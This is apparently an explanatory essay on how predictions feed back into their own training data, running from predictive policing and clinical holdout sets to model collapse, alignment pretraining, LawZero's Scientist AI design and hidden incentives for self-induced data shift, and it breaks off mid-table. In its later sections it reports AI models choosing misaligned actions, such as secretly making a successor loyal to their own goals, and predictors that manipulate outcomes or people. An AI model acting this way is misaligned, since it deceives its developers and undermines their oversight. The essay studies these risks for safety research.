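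Other deployed models have looked stable. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes models that helped doctors decide which patients with COVID-19 to admit. Frequent checks found that their performance held steady for both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* reports consistent performance on live data for a model that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients. These are observations, while the figures given above for damage from retraining all come from simulations. Still, steady accuracy could mean that a model had little effect on patients, or that its effects did not change the ranking.

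### Why patrols return to the same streets

A prediction can also distort the data without changing the outcome. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses records of past crimes to decide where police should patrol. Officers mostly find crimes where the software sends them, so its next predictions depend on its earlier ones even if the patrols have no effect on crime.

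Their model is an urn of red and black balls, which represent recorded crimes in areas A and B. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the area it represents, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of patrols going to area A eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Early luck determines where it settles, and the police never learn that the areas are the same.

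If two areas' crime rates differ even slightly, one area ends up with all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% rate in area A and an 11% rate in area B. When patrols are split evenly, B produces 11 of every 21 new crime records on average. B therefore gets slightly more than half of the later patrols, which raises its share of new records further, and this repeats until A is no longer patrolled.

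They tested the model with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in 2016 to study the policing software PredPol. One pair of areas had 609 and 379 recorded incidents, and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Based on those rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them in the simulations. Giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, so that the model forgot old records, did not prevent this because the old records had determined where patrols went to collect new ones.

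Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the officer goes. If reported crimes have the same weight as crimes that officers discover, the paper's formula gives the first area a share of about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate and that years of heavy patrols have not changed how willing they are to call the police.

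The correction is to leave some of the discovered crimes out of the records. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the police leave out 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. If the crime rates are equal, the two areas then contribute equally to the records, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the true ratio. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's input without changing the software, and its predictions then varied around the true ratio with a lot of noise.

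This correction removes the influence of earlier predictions on which crimes enter the records, if the police know how likely each patrol was and never stop visiting any area. It would not remove any influence the predictions have on crime itself. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if officers do not discover crimes at the true rate.

### Withholding the score from some patients

Sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas would also produce records that do not depend on the predictions. The medical equivalent is a holdout set of patients whom doctors treat without the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea from a suggestion by Liley and colleagues. A holdout set is the practical counterpart of erasure, except that the hospital withholds the score from only a few patients at a time while everyone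 else still benefits from it.

Suppose the hospital randomly chooses 100 of its 1,000 patients and does not calculate their scores. In this example, doctors treated no one before the score existed, so they do not treat these 100 patients. About 40 have complications, so the hospital estimates the risk without treatment at about 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 5 percentage points. With treatment, only about 10 would have had complications, so getting this estimate leads to about 30 extra complications.

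The hospital cannot avoid this drawback by using data from patients who were scored but not treated. Doctors usually have a reason for not treating someone with a high score, so these patients may differ from the rest.

A smaller holdout set harms fewer people but is more likely to give a misleading estimate. If the estimate happens to be 20% or lower, doctors will stop treating everyone for a year. The last column of this table includes the expected harm from that mistake.

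| Patients without a score | Standard error | Extra complications among them | Chance of an estimate of 20% or lower | Expected extra complications in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 7.5 | 2.9% | 16 |
| 40 | 7.7 points | 12 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30 | below 0.01% | 30 |

A set of 40 is the best of the three because the hospital only needs to know whether the risk is above 20%. A score that has to distinguish many kinds of patients would need a larger set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost can be limited to growing in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. A hospital system with eight times as many patients would then have about four times the cost. With a score that stays slightly biased, the cost grows in proportion to N, so the holdout set is better when there are enough patients.

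Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be the less ethical choice, because it spreads the harm from a bad score over all patients. In the example, 30 extra complications are better than the 150 a year caused by alternating scores, but keeping the first score would cause none as long as the untreated risk stays at 40%. The argument therefore depends on their assumption that the world will change enough to make the old score unreliable. Ansari and colleagues object that a holdout set amounts to a trial that never ends. Once the score is part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of treatment.

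### What a holdout set leaves in

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin can lower the risk. Women in the holdout set would not receive a score at their first scan, and doctors would treat them according to best practice without one. The method assumes that these women's outcomes are what they would be if no one were using the score.

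That assumption becomes doubtful once doctors have used a score for years, because they may have learned which patients tend to get high scores. Suppose doctors in the hospital example now recognise 80% of the high-risk patients in the holdout set and treat them anyway. The complication rate in that group is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, instead of 40%. The new score for these patients is therefore 16%, which is below the threshold, so doctors following the hospital's rule would stop treating patients they had learned to treat from the old score.

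The risk is 16% when a hospital withholds this year's score from doctors who remember the earlier ones. It would still be 40% if doctors had never seen any scores. A larger holdout set would only measure the 16% more precisely. The hospital also couldn't tell from these patients alone whether the risk had fallen because doctors had learned from the score or because the disease had become milder.

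The holdout set can also be biased in the opposite direction. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias, in which doctors defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been right. Doctors who have relied on a score for years may have become worse at recognising danger without it. If they used to treat some patients on their own judgement, the holdout set would then have more complications than their hospital had before the score.

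van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors have access to the score and others do not. If the second group has never seen it, their patients provide a better estimate of the untouched outcome than a holdout set among experienced users. But if the trial begins after ten years of scores, both groups have the same habits, and removing the score from one of them removes only its present advice.

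A patient in this year's holdout set may still be affected by last year's score, for example by taking blood-pressure tablets that a doctor prescribed because of it. Liley and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each round starts with new patients or that earlier treatments have worn off. That may be reasonable for a short course of treatment, but it is much less so for tablets that people take for life.

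## What happens when a language model is trained on its own earlier text and on text about it?

A hospital can look up which of its patients had a risk score, but the developers of a language model have no similar list showing which of their training text came from earlier models. They train on trillions of words, many of them from the web, where people have been posting the output of earlier models for years.

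Suppose the bank's forecaster is a language model that also writes articles about the bank. The simplest way an old version can influence a new one is copying, where its articles end up in the new version's corpus (the documents it is trained on). The old version can also influence what people write. Its readers may repeat its claims and phrases, or withdraw money, which journalists may then report. Finally, people write about the forecaster itself, and the new version learns from what they say. Most of the research so far is about copying.

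### When generated text replaces human text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a second model on that dataset, used the second model to produce another dataset, and continued this way for several generations.

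The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When they kept none of the original articles, later generations lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they mixed a random 10% of the originals into each generation's data, the loss was minor.

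Later models also wrote more passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with a few that it would never have written. In one test, the researchers gave the models a passage about who built medieval church towers. The first model continued with muddled remarks about architecture, but by the fifth generation the text was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

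Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. They trace it to errors from finite samples, from models that may be too simple to represent the data, and from imperfect training methods. Finite samples are enough to cause collapse by themselves. Suppose that one in every thousand articles about the bank mentions that it survived a run in 1932, and that each new model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If one model writes 1,000 articles to train the next, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the run. In that case, no later model will mention it either.

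If two articles instead of one happen to mention the run of 1932, the next model will mention it twice as often. The frequency keeps changing at random until it reaches either zero or 100%, where it stays. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of ending at 100% equals the original frequency, so the run has a 99.9% chance of disappearing and a 0.1% chance of taking over every article. The average frequency across all possible histories is still one in a thousand. *Context Collapse* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should study what almost every sequence of models does and pay less attention to the average.

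Nobody in this experiment read the generated text, so it could not change what anybody believed or did. The experiment also assumed that people had completely or almost completely stopped writing.

### What changes if developers keep the old data?

Developers usually add to their data instead of replacing it. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared training each new model only on the previous model's text with training it on all the text so far, including the original data.

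Researchers trained four small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each later round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch. The error on real test stories rose from round to round for every model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

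Accumulation also gives a model more data, which could explain the difference. To check, the researchers grew the replacement dataset at the same rate but still used only the latest model's text. The models still deteriorated, though more slowly, so the benefit came from keeping the older text.

A simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why. If T is the number of data points added per round, d the number of features and σ² the variance of the noise, the error after n rounds is

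replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, which learned from real data only. When developers replace the data, each round adds a full dose of new noise to the errors that the model has inherited. When they accumulate it, the data from round i are only 1/i of the pool at the time, so their noise moves the model by 1/i as much. Squaring this gives 1/i², and the sum can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of c. Its middle column, which is approximate, describes a dataset that grows but contains only the latest model's output.

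| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation worked less well for images. The researchers trained a sequence of models on photographs of faces, and the error still rose slowly when they kept all the data. The later models preserved broad features such as gender but stopped producing glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on an accumulated mixture performs worse than one trained on real data alone, even if its error stays bounded.

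Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, and some of the definitions conflict. In one study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that accumulation prevents collapse, because they counted only errors that grow without limit.

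Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data, which they consider unrealistic. They do take the loss of rare material seriously. Some of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their conclusion is not independent, but their point about deletion is hard to dispute, because a developer who has a copy of Wikipedia from 2020 has no reason to delete it.

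For a designer who wants to leave out a predictor's influence, it matters more that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in the TinyStories experiment. The "real" data were therefore already a language model's work, and the later models stayed close to them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model learns only from stable sources. Collapse research measures whether models drift away from their starting data, but a sequence of models that never drifts could still preserve the influence of whichever model came first.

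### How long does an old model's influence last?

Hardt applies his theory of stable signals to this question. He assumes that developers have unlimited data and that training reproduces the corpus perfectly, so chance plays no part. Each round's corpus contains fresh human text and text generated by the latest model. The human text is the stable signal, and the model influences its successor through the generated text.

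Suppose a rumour that a bank once hid its losses appears in 10% of the articles people write about the bank, but in 50% of the articles an early model writes about it. If 90% of the articles in the next model's training corpus come from that early model and 10% are newly written by people, the rumour appears in 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46% of the corpus, and so in 46% of the next model's articles. The gap between the model's articles and people's has fallen from 40 percentage points to 36.

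In general, if L is the generated share, P the frequency in the latest model's text and P* the frequency in fresh text, then

next P = (1 − L) × P* + L × P

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

next P − P* = L × (P − P*)

so each round multiplies the error by L. With L at 0.9, the error halves in about seven rounds. Hardt derives the same result for every possible next word in every context, as long as each context keeps appearing in the data. If L is 1, nothing changes, because a perfect copy of a corpus has the same frequencies as the corpus.

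The error still shrinks towards zero if the fresh share falls over time, as long as it meets Hardt's condition that the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of a half, a third, a quarter and so on meet this condition. If the share instead halves every round, from a half to a quarter to an eighth, about 29% of the original error never goes away.

If the developers never discard anything, each round reduces the error only to 1 − r/N of its previous value, where N is the number of documents in the pool after that round's additions and r is the number of new human documents among them. Adding the latest model's text doesn't change the pool's frequencies, because that text has the same frequencies as the pool the model learned from. But it makes the pool larger, so each new batch of human text counts for less.

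Suppose the pool starts with 100 documents and grows by 100 each round, 10 of them fresh. The error shrinks by a fraction of 10/200 in the first round, 10/300 in the second, 10/400 in the third, and so on. These fractions add up to roughly 0.1 × ln(t) after t rounds, so the error falls roughly in proportion to t^−0.1. Halving the error takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many rounds.

| Rounds | Rumour in the model's articles, old data discarded | Rumour in the model's articles, all data kept |
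|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 29% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 31% |

No developer will retrain a model a thousand times on this schedule, so in practice the rumour would never return to 10%. The error falls much faster when a larger share of the additions is fresh. If half of them are fresh, it falls as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes only four times as many rounds.

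Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping old data protects a sequence of models, while in Hardt's calculation it does harm, because the two results concern different errors. Gerstgrasser's experiments treated the first dataset as correct, and the danger was random noise, which old data dilute. Hardt's calculation has no noise, and the error comes from an early model whose text is still in the pool. A developer who keeps everything therefore reduces the effect of random noise but also preserves what old models wrote.

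It would be better to keep the old human text and discard the old generated text. That requires knowing which is which.

### Has the fresh text stayed fresh?

Hardt also assumes in this calculation that P*, the human source, does not change. In the example, people mention the rumour in 10% of their articles no matter how many of the model's articles they have read. He lets the stable signal drift in other parts of his theory, but not in the part about language models.

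Real writers might repeat the rumour after reading it often enough. Suppose that in every round, the human frequency moves 5% of the way towards the model's. The corpus is again 90% generated and 10% fresh, and the developers train only on the latest round. In the first round, the model's frequency falls from 50% to 46%, as before, but the human frequency rises from 10% to 12%. In the second round, the model's falls to 42.6% and the human frequency rises to 13.7%. After twenty rounds they are less than 2 points apart, and both eventually settle at 23.3%.

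An engineer who compared the model with fresh human text at that point would find no error, because the two would match. Yet the model's early mistake has more than doubled how often people repeat the rumour.

If k is the share of the gap that people close in each round, their frequency rises in total by

k / (1 − L + k) × the original gap

Here that is 0.05/0.15, or a third of 40 points. The result depends heavily on k:

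| Share of the gap that people close per round | Where the model and the writers settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 23.3% |
| 10% | 30% |

As with the bank's depositors, the effect lasts only if people remember what they have read. If they repeat the rumour only while they are reading the model's articles, and otherwise go back to 10%, the model returns to 10% almost as quickly as it does in Hardt's version.

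None of the studies cited here measures k, and 5% is only an illustration. Measuring k would be difficult. Researchers could compare people who read a model's articles with people who don't, but some of the second group would hear the rumour from the first. They could avoid this problem by comparing with articles from before the first model, but the writers and the bank might have changed for other reasons.

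The studies of collapse mostly treat human authorship as proof that text is uncontaminated. Shumailov and colleagues, for instance, argue that data about genuine human interactions with language models will become increasingly valuable. Such data would protect against the loss of rare words and facts, since people are more varied than a model trained on its own output. But people replying to a chatbot have just read what it wrote, so these conversations are among the worst sources of text that models have not influenced.

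### What a filter can and cannot remove

Developers could remove generated text before training, but they would first have to find it. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detection method, earlier studies of collapse describe how models deteriorate but don't explain how to tell whether an unlabelled corpus contains generated text. Many documents also mix human and generated text, because people ask a model for a draft and then rewrite part of it.

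In the rumour example, developers who had a perfect filter and used it from the first round would train only on human text. The next model would then mention the rumour in 10% of its articles, and people would have little opportunity to pick it up. The rates for the model and for people would both settle at 11.9%, compared with 23.3% without a filter.

If the developers first use the filter after twenty rounds, it hardly helps. By then, 22.8% of the articles that people write mention the rumour, and the filter leaves them all in the corpus because people wrote them. The rate settles at 22.9% for both the model and the writers. Filtering stops copied text from spreading an error further, but it doesn't undo what readers have already learned from that text.

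The same is true of turns of phrase. If students learn to write from a model's essays, their own essays will have its vocabulary and structure, and a perfect detector of machine authorship should let them through. (An imperfect one might delete them, and the corpus would then lose the work of real people.)

A forecast's effects on events are harder still to remove. Suppose an old forecast started a run on a bank, and a journalist who has never used a language model accurately reported that customers withdrew 40% of deposits. Like the bank's own records, the report contains the effects of the forecast. If developers removed the report, the new model would lack information about the run and would estimate the bank's present condition incorrectly. To recover the outcome unaffected by the forecast, somebody would have to work out what the journalist would have reported without it. Analyzing writing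 style cannot answer that, because it is a question about banks and depositors.

Developers could train a model only on text from before the first language model. That avoids all these forms of influence, but the text goes out of date, as the bank's records from before the first forecast did.

### When the text is about the model

People also write about AI systems, and a model trained on what they write may come to resemble the description. If a thousand articles claim that AI assistants deceive their users, a language model learns that deception usually follows the words "the AI assistant". When developers use the model as an AI assistant, it may continue the pattern. This is close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, except that the prophecy changes the system's behaviour directly through training, without people having to believe it and act on it.

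Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The list flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage.
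- Two further models learned from the unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations. For the other, they described AI systems that considered behaving badly and decided against it.

The invented documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers or users would want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

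Claude Opus 4.5 had written some of the questions from articles and similar material about AI safety, and the rest from textbooks. The invented documents covered only situations like those in the AI safety questions, so the textbook questions tested whether the effect would carry over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
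|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad publicity makes models behave worse is weaker. The increase from 45% to 51% is small, and it disappeared on the textbook questions. Choosing at random would produce 50%, so a model that misbehaves 51% of the time may have no firm tendency either way.

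The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm, since removing the discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as frightening stories, so we can't tell from the experiment which part mattered. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of AI in high-stakes situations, and probably had not learned the considerations that might lead an AI to behave badly.

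The researchers then trained every model further using the same procedure, as developers normally do before release to make a model helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with the favourable stories chose it 9% of the time. The model with the unfavourable stories did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to train away, though in some other versions of the experiment the harm lasted.

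A fairly small amount of text can also have a large effect if a model is trained on it late. The researchers trained a finished model on an extra batch of 500 million tokens of favourable stories, about a tenth of the amount in the main experiment. After the later safety training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout.

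These models are far smaller than those companies now release, and answering a two-option question is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers could train each version only once, so they do not know how much the results would vary by chance. Their safety training was also simpler than what leading developers use, and more thorough training might remove more of the difference. The models trained on favourable stories scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

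The experiment concerns stories about AI in general, and none of the invented documents described a real predecessor of the model trained on them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a more direct case. Transcripts from a published experiment on earlier Claude models had entered the training data, and an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from the experiment's fictional scenario as if they were true.

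Text that people write because of a system's answers is an awkward case for a designer who wants to exclude a predictor's whole history. It belongs to that history because the answers caused it. But Tice and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out all text about AI does not give a neutral starting point. A model trained without such text behaves differently from one trained on ordinary text, and worse than one trained on examples of well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues have also published about 11 billion tokens of their invented documents, which include stories of both well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Any developer who collects text from the web without checking for these documents could train the next model on both kinds.

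## How does the Scientist AI design treat the answers of earlier versions?

Developers who cannot remove a model's old answers from its training data could at least label them. Labelling is a central part of the Scientist AI, a system under development at LawZero, the non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the project, Bengio (2025) compared the system to the laws of physics, which can be used to make predictions but have no preference about what happens. He wanted to train a predictor that works out how probable a statement is, given all the available data. The predictor must not learn from how its answers turn out in the world or from its own forecasts of how they would turn out. Otherwise training might favour answers that influence people, for example by persuading engineers to give the system more computing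 power.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned these ideas into definitions and requirements. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. In its design, one program labels the training data, a neural network called the Predictor learns from the labeled data, and an outer program called the Scaffold decides which answers to publish. If the design works, the Predictor has no goals, and any goals the system has are in the Scaffold, where people can inspect them.

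### Which answers can have caused the data?

The Predictor learns from a dataset that stays fixed for the whole training run. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(statement) = P_0(statement | D_n)

where D_n is a dataset of n records and P_0 gives the probabilities before anyone has looked at the data. Conditioning on the records gives more weight to the causal models that explain them well. A causal model specifies, for each variable, which other variables determine it. Published answers are variables too, since they can cause things.

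The design excludes every causal model in which the current version's published answers cause any of the records it learned from. It then divides all variables into the past, which contains the records and everything that could have caused them, and the future, which contains everything else, including whatever the current version will publish.

The current version's answers cannot have caused the records it learned from. If a forecaster learns from data up to December and publishes a figure in January, that figure cannot have caused December's withdrawals. But the rule covers only one version at a time, because the number n is attached to the answers as well as to the records. Suppose version 1 of a bank's forecaster learns from 120 monthly records and publishes forecasts for a year, and version 2 then learns from 132. Version 1's answers can be causes of the twelve new records, though not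 of the first 120. When the developers train version 2, they should therefore count version 1's answers among the possible causes of its data, as they would interest rates and the weather. Bengio and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it follows from their numbering.

### How the design handles the present answer

In this invented example, a bank has a 20% chance of being weak. A weak bank has a 90% chance of a run this month, whatever anyone publishes. A sound bank has a 10% chance if depositors stay calm, but if they read a forecast of 60% or more, they panic and the chance rises to 90%.

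Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat a published answer as an intervention, written do(published = 90%), which sets the figure to 90% regardless of why anyone would choose it. Depositors still panic, but the chance that the bank is weak stays at 20%. In general, an intervention on the answer may change the probabilities of future variables but not of past ones. By contrast, someone who hears that a careful forecaster has published 90% might conclude that the bank is probably weak, since the forecaster may have seen its accounts. The Predictor must not reason this way about its own answers, or it could treat an alarming answer as evidence that the alarm was justified.

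The Scaffold can then ask the Predictor what would happen after each possible answer.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run |
|---|---|
| None, or below 60% | 26% |
| 60% or more | 90% |

An answer q to the question of whether there will be a run is self-consistent if

q = Q(run | do(published = q))

where Q is the probability that the Predictor gives. Both 26% and 90% meet this condition. The design thus aims to publish an answer that is right with its own influence included, unlike a counterfactual oracle, which aims to leave that influence out.

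When there are several self-consistent answers, the Scaffold chooses between them using explicit rules that people have audited, such as taking the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least about the future. Both rules give 26% here. If the self-consistent answers were 5% and 60%, the first rule would give 5% and the second would give 60%, which commits less because it is closer to 50%. Heitzig would avoid the choice by reporting a range.

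When no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest to being so. This was the case in the earlier bank example, where a forecast of 50% or more led the government to guarantee all deposits.

The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with publishing nothing. At this bank, publishing 90% raises the odds of a run from about 0.35 to 9, a factor of 26, so a guardrail with any reasonable threshold would block it. But the comparison assumes that publishing nothing is safe. If depositors trust the forecaster so much that they panic when a figure is missing, the chance of a run is 90% either way. Publishing 90% then seems to add no risk, so the guardrail allows it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need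 separate analysis.

This guardrail excludes the present answer, because it compares publishing that answer with withholding it. To measure the safety of the whole system, Bengio and colleagues exclude all of the current version's answers by comparing against a world in which it never answers anything. Both comparisons still include what earlier versions published.

The current version's dataset does not include the answers that version has already published. For example, if the dataset closed in December, it lacks a forecast the Predictor published in January, even though that forecast is a past event by March. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can take the January forecast into account only if the Scaffold includes it in the March question. The design allows this but does not require it.

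All of this requires the Predictor to accurately predict how people would react to answers it has not given. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. They also assume that future events are governed by the same rules as similar past events. The first version would have to infer depositors' reactions from how they responded to other forecasters, but later versions would have records of how depositors responded to the Predictor itself.

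### What the second version learns from

The effects of version 1's answers cannot change version 1, because its dataset is closed. Bengio and colleagues do let developers add observed effects to a larger dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. Suppose version 1's Scaffold had a badly written rule, so it published 90% in March, and customers then withdrew 40% of deposits. Version 2's dataset might contain these records:

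| What happened | How the dataset records it |
|---|---|
| Version 1 published 90% | "Version 1 said on 1 March that a run had a 90% chance" |
| A newspaper repeated the figure | "The newspaper said on 2 March that a run was likely" |
| Customers withdrew their money | "Customers withdrew 40% of deposits in March" |

The first two are what Bengio and colleagues call communication acts. Each is recorded with who said it, where and when, but not whether it was true. The third is a factual observation, a term they reserve for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Contextualization rewrites all the training data in these two forms, and anything doubtful is recorded as a communication act. In his talk, Bengio called it a "truthification pipeline", because "someone wrote X" can be true even when X is false.

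Contextualization would help reduce the copying that spreads a language model's mistakes. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine that someone floods the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text would tend to repeat them. A model trained on contextualized text would learn more about the people who make such claims, without necessarily agreeing with them. Similarly, version 2 could learn that version 1 often predicted runs without learning to predict them itself.

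The Predictor still has to estimate how strongly the claims count as evidence. The design makes it treat the truth of each recorded claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Suppose an article accusing a bank of hiding losses is twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true. Ten independent articles would multiply the odds that it is true by 2^10, or about 1,000. If all ten repeat one answer by version 1, they should multiply the odds by no more than 2, and by less if version 2 already has the data version 1 used. The records name each journalist and give the date but may not show that she got the story from version 1, so the Predictor would have to infer that.

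Contextualization does not mark the influence of earlier answers on events. The dataset correctly records the 40% withdrawal as a fact, just as it would if no forecast had frightened anyone. That record could still mislead version 2, depending on how version 2 explains the withdrawal.

If version 2 ignores the forecast, the run raises its estimate of the chance that the bank is weak from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. Version 2 would then predict a 65% chance of a run in April even if nobody published a forecast, and publishing that figure would start another panic. If version 2 accounts for the panic that alarming forecasts cause, its estimate stays at 20%, because a run was 90% likely whether the bank was weak or sound. The chance of a run in April without a forecast is then still 26%.

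If version 2 assigns a 50% probability to forecasts causing panics, the March run raises its probability that the bank is weak to 31%. More months with the same alarming forecast can raise it to 33% but no further, since a weak bank and a sound bank with frightened depositors produce the same records. Only a month without an alarming forecast could distinguish the two. In their argument for accuracy, Bengio and colleagues assume that the data become informative enough about causes as the dataset grows. This is less likely when a forecaster keeps publishing the same forecast.

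Treating old answers as causes is still an advantage over ordinary retraining, which fits a model to the withdrawals without modeling why they happened. It also gives developers a reason to keep the old answers in the data, because version 2 could not attribute the run to version 1's March answer without a record of that answer.

### Biased data without an incentive

Version 1's answer may have distorted version 2's data, but training didn't reward version 1 for this, because it had ended before version 1 published anything. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward attempts to manipulate future data.

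John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that we have no special reason to expect a learning algorithm to produce self-fulfilling predictions, because it treats data about itself like any other data. Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that this depends on how the algorithm is trained. If it is trained on a fixed set of past outcomes, its predictions cannot change them. But if developers let it make predictions and then adjust it according to what happens next, training will favour predictions that make themselves true.

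Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, showed that predictions can become self-fulfilling even without such a reward. In her example, A happens 99% of the time after a prediction of A, and B always happens after a prediction of B. The learner does not know that its predictions affect the outcome. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts each one at that rate. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the learner starts to predict B slightly more often and eventually predicts nothing else. This happens because its predictions bias the outcomes it counts, not because its training rewards B for being easier to predict. If it retrained each time on only the latest outcomes, the share of A would halve in about 69 rounds.

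The Scientist AI should avoid this particular drift if it correctly treats published answers as causes, because it would learn that A nearly always follows a prediction of A. In a case closer to the enlarged dataset, Maxwell suggested that a predictor given data about its own past predictions and their results might learn to make "more self-fulfilling" ones. Labelling should help prevent this in the Scientist AI, because version 2 can learn what version 1 tended to say without having to say it too. Even if version 2 picked up the habit, it would have no incentive to make such predictions, because its new answers cannot improve its fit to old records.

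### When an outer loop rewards influence

An incentive can appear if developers choose among models according to what happened after deployment. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own data. They call an incentive hidden if the system could do better by causing such a change but its training does not teach it to. They were concerned that a seemingly harmless change to the training method could reveal the incentive.

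In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each have an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. This dishonest prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but reduces the error later.

In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

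| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
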